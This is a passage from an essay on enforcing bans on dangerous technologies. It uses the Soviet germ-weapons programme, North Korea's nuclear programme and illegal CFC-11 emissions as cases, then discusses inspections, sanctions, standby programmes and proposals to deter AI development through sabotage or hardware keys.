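Some forbidden activities add a little harm each year. Suppose a treaty cuts the world's emissions of a gas from 100 units a year to zero, but one state secretly emits 10 units a year for six years. The total is 60 units, or about seven months of emissions at the old rate. Even if the other states detect the cheating late, they can still prevent most of the harm.

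With other activities, a single breach can cause a catastrophe. Suppose one state secretly keeps an engineered virus that could kill billions, and the virus has a 2 per cent chance of escaping each year. The chance of an escape within six years is about 11 per cent, and catching the state in the seventh year would not undo an escape that had already happened.

A treaty on the gas will achieve most of its purpose if it deters most cheats most of the time, so the main question is whether cheating benefits a state over the long run. With the virus, the other states have to win the race almost every time. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that bans can be useful even when states violate them. Only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on such weapons could not admit it to colleagues.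 Trager thinks these weapons have probably had much less effect on world affairs as a result. This argument supports a ban well if each additional arsenal adds to the danger, but not if one arsenal is enough to end civilisation.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons. President Nixon renounced offensive germ weapons in 1969. He signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

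The United States gave up a working arsenal. Davis writes that its armed forces had approved seven agents, and that plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons a month. The Soviet government did not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to disarm, and regarded the convention as worthless. In 1973 and 1974 it founded Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise, though civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the defence ministry's own germ-weapons facilities probably employed another 15,000.

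Soviet leaders may have had other motives. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) argues that Soviet biology was backward, and that biologists "played the military card" to get support for genetic engineering. The evidence is thin because the official documents are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's staff, and even its managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

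An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a magazine reported the leak that November, and Western agencies alleged a breach of the convention. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed, and refused to let independent scientists investigate.

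The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the West. The programme he described was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, the convention had been in force for more than 14 years.

Britain and the United States responded quietly. Their joint team visited Biopreparat sites in secret in January 1991. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, arrived in 1992, and the two governments were still openly challenging Russia about the programme in 1993. They also paid to convert laboratories to civilian work. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, high-level officials again claim that the programme was purely defensive, and he suspects that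 parts of it continue. Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had never been able to visit the defence ministry's own sites.

In the example with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, getting caught after 14 years would have made cheating a mistake. But that assumes a severe and permanent punishment, which the Soviet Union never faced. If the expected loss was only 0.5 a year, cheating became worthwhile after a little over four years. Western governments had reasons to be gentle because they wanted nuclear treaties and a peaceful end to the Cold War, and a future cheat might expect them to have reasons to be gentle again.

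The episode also tests More's charge, because the United States did disarm unilaterally in this one field. Nobody attacked it with germ weapons, and it still had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it could have suffered badly. Davis says that the Soviet Union had missiles able to deliver plague before 1985 and was breeding strains that resisted several antibiotics. The West lacked suitable medicines and had neglected the threat. After the renunciation, governments cut budgets, closed intelligence desks and moved their experts to other jobs. Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only a weapon's explosive power matters. A state can give up a weapon and still avoid this mistake if it continues to fund defences and people who watch its rivals.

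### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons, but did not allow the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect until 1992. Within months, the agency's chemists found that North Korea had separated plutonium in three different years, beginning in 1989, although it admitted to doing so only once. The agency therefore first detected the breach about three years after it began, but less than a year after inspectors arrived.

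The agency then asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on a second route to the bomb, using enriched uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003 with one day's notice, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has made no practical difference.

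North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, 45 months after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had announced its departure and thrown out the inspectors, so the other members did not have to detect the defection, but they still did not stop it. A war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, at great risk, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until five days after the test. The sanctions later became much harsher, but North Korea carried out five more tests and now has an estimated 50 warheads.

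The agreements did slow North Korea down. The reactor that made the plutonium stayed shut for about eight years after 1994, and without the freeze the country could presumably have built many more bombs by 2002. But the case is a bad precedent for relying on detection alone, because other states may never respond to a violation if the defector's neighbours fear the response more than the weapon.

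### Illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Because it damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol banned its production for nearly all uses, with a final deadline of 2010 for developing countries. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the gas's concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster as countries stopped making it.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government chemist, and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions of the banned gas had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. That summer journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 a team that included Matthew Rigby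 and Sunyoung Park used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, to eastern China. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few monitoring stations are near enough to other industrial regions.

China inspected its foam industry and shut down illegal producers. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before the breach, and scientists concluded that the ozone layer's recovery had probably not been substantially delayed. Detection took five or six years, and the main response took about another year.

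This was the mildest of the three cases, and in several ways the easiest to deal with. The culprits were firms breaking Chinese law, and there is no public evidence that the government ordered or approved the breach. China gained little from the cheap foam and could end the breach without weakening itself. Substitutes were already on the market. The gas also spreads through the whole atmosphere, so monitors could detect it from a mountain in Hawaii without any government's permission. A laboratory altering a virus gives off no such signal unless something escapes.

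### What inspectors can and cannot find

Contrary to Hughes's account, official records from 2001 show that the United States rejected only the draft protocol on declarations and inspections, not the Biological Weapons Convention itself. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the decision in Geneva on 25 July. His speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), lists the convention among the agreements in force that the United States supports. At a press conference that day, recorded in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that the convention's prohibitions still bound all 143 parties. He also offered to take part in the negotiating group's remaining work, but the talks soon collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in the journal of the Arms Control Association.

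Mahley objected mainly that biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. Chemical weapons require toxic, corrosive ingredients that only a limited number of plants make. These plants are recognisable, so inspectors can visit each one regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could do weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they kept changing. Each country would declare a nearly random selection of its facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

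Whether he is right depends on the size of the weapons programme. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year, and that an inspector who visits a weapons site has an even chance of noticing. A single secret site then has a 0.25 per cent chance of being discovered each year, far below the 2.6 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. But a programme with 52 sites, like Biopreparat, would have about a 12 per cent chance of being discovered each year. The cheat would try to keep its weapons sites off the list, but that is difficult with large plants that are supposed to look civilian. So the protocol might have done little against a small programme but a fair amount against one as large as the Soviet Union's.

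Supporters of the protocol wanted governments considering a violation to be less sure they could hide it, though they never expected to catch every violator. Most of the negotiating states seemed to think the draft would create that doubt. American opposition may not have been the only obstacle, since some other states were holding out for terms that would have weakened export controls.

Trager gives a different explanation for why the chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. Powerful countries thought chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield, so they cared more about whether others were complying. If that is the main reason, states might accept much stricter inspection for a technology they really feared. Mahley's objection would still apply, since a vaccine plant would look like a weapons plant however many inspectors there were.

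Visits to suspected sites are more promising than random ones, and Mahley conceded that they could have some value. In 1989 Western governments learned from Pasechnik where to look, but the convention gave them no right to send inspectors. Inspectors arrived more than a year after he defected and visited only the sites that Moscow agreed to show them.

Inspectors can also fail by suspecting weapons that don't exist. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations teams in Iraq had far greater powers than arms treaties usually give inspectors. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its germ weapons that year, but it had lied so often that in 1999, according to Davis, the inspectors had no confidence that the programme was over. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly for this reason, and found no germ weapons. According to Hughes, the mobile weapons laboratories the Bush administration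 had described were a fabrication.

False accusations become likely when many states are under suspicion for a long time. If 20 states all comply, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of being falsely accused, the chance of at least one false accusation in ten years is about 87 per cent. More sensitive methods detect violations sooner but usually produce more false alarms.

### Sanctions and standby programmes

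Economic sanctions raise the yearly loss l, but they usually cost the countries that impose them something too, and a single large trading partner can undo most of the effect by refusing to join. Hughes complains that the United Nations could not put enough pressure on Iraq, Iran or North Korea to make them cooperate with inspectors. If states agreed in advance on the penalties he wanted, they would not have to negotiate after every breach, so they could respond faster and the threat would be more believable. However, governments would then have to punish friends as readily as enemies, and few would sincerely promise to do that.

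Finke assumes that an agreement on AI would have little material force behind it, and that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with others. If advanced AI let a country produce nearly everything it needed, that country would have much less to lose by damaging its reputation.

Sanctions work best against slow, cumulative breaches by states that depend on trade. Because they take years to hurt, they are least useful against a defector that may need only months to develop a decisive technology.

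States that have given up a technology can also respond faster by running a standby programme, which keeps some people and equipment ready to build defences or catch up if someone defects. The United States learned the value of this after it and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with two days' notice. The Americans were testing underground again within about two weeks, but needed nearly eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. When the two countries banned atmospheric tests in 1963, the American government promised its generals that it would stay ready to restart them quickly.

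However, a standby programme also shortens its owner's breakout time. Suppose two rivals train staff and keep laboratories open, which cuts each one's response time from 36 to 12 months but also cuts its breakout time from 30 to 10 months. Even if one detected the other's breach immediately, its response would come 2 months too late. Without the programmes it would have come 6 months too late, so they help a little, but a crisis would now develop three times as fast.

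A standby programme may also look like cheating. Research on defence against germs can involve making them. Mahley refused to open the American programme fully because the disclosures would reveal too much. A rival that sees secret laboratories and hears only assurances may conclude, as Soviet leaders did, that the other side never stopped.

States can reduce this problem by keeping defences on standby instead of weapons. Vaccine stockpiles, factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine, and waste water screening all speed up the response and do little to help anyone attack. For autonomous weapons, Trager suggests letting a few states develop the technology while the rest give it up in return for security guarantees. The privileged states would have the means and a motive to enforce the rule, as the nuclear powers do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the arrangement offers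 no protection if one of the privileged states defects.

### Threatened sabotage

If a defector can break out within months, only a very fast response can work. For AI, that response could be the threat of sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and want states to maintain it deliberately. It requires no treaty, and if the threat is credible, states may never have to carry it out.

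Barnett and Scher warned that the threat works only while states can see and damage each other's projects. Security would therefore have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the systems but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage the projects. Each government also has a reason to improve its security, and every improvement would make its rivals more nervous.

Sabotage may also lead the target to hide its work. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret effort to get the bomb. Sabotage can therefore delay one project but make the next one take longer to detect.

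The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. A government whose data centre has just exploded may retaliate, and it may not know whether the attack was meant to stop one project or to disarm the country. If each act of sabotage had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a major war, and one occurred every two years, the chance of such a war within 20 years would be about 40 per cent. False alarms add to the risk, since a state that has only weeks to act has little time to check its evidence.

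Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reduce these dangers by making clear in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities. This would help, but the incentive to strike early would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of a race for AI when states believe that AI will be decisive, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. That belief makes an early attack attractive as well as making later punishment useless, whether or not it is true.

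Finke mentions a way to respond almost immediately without bombing anything. The parties to an agreement would hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A mistaken shutdown would be easy to reverse. But each government would have to give its rivals the power to switch off machines its economy might depend on, and the keys would not stop a defector from using chips it had made or hidden outside the scheme.
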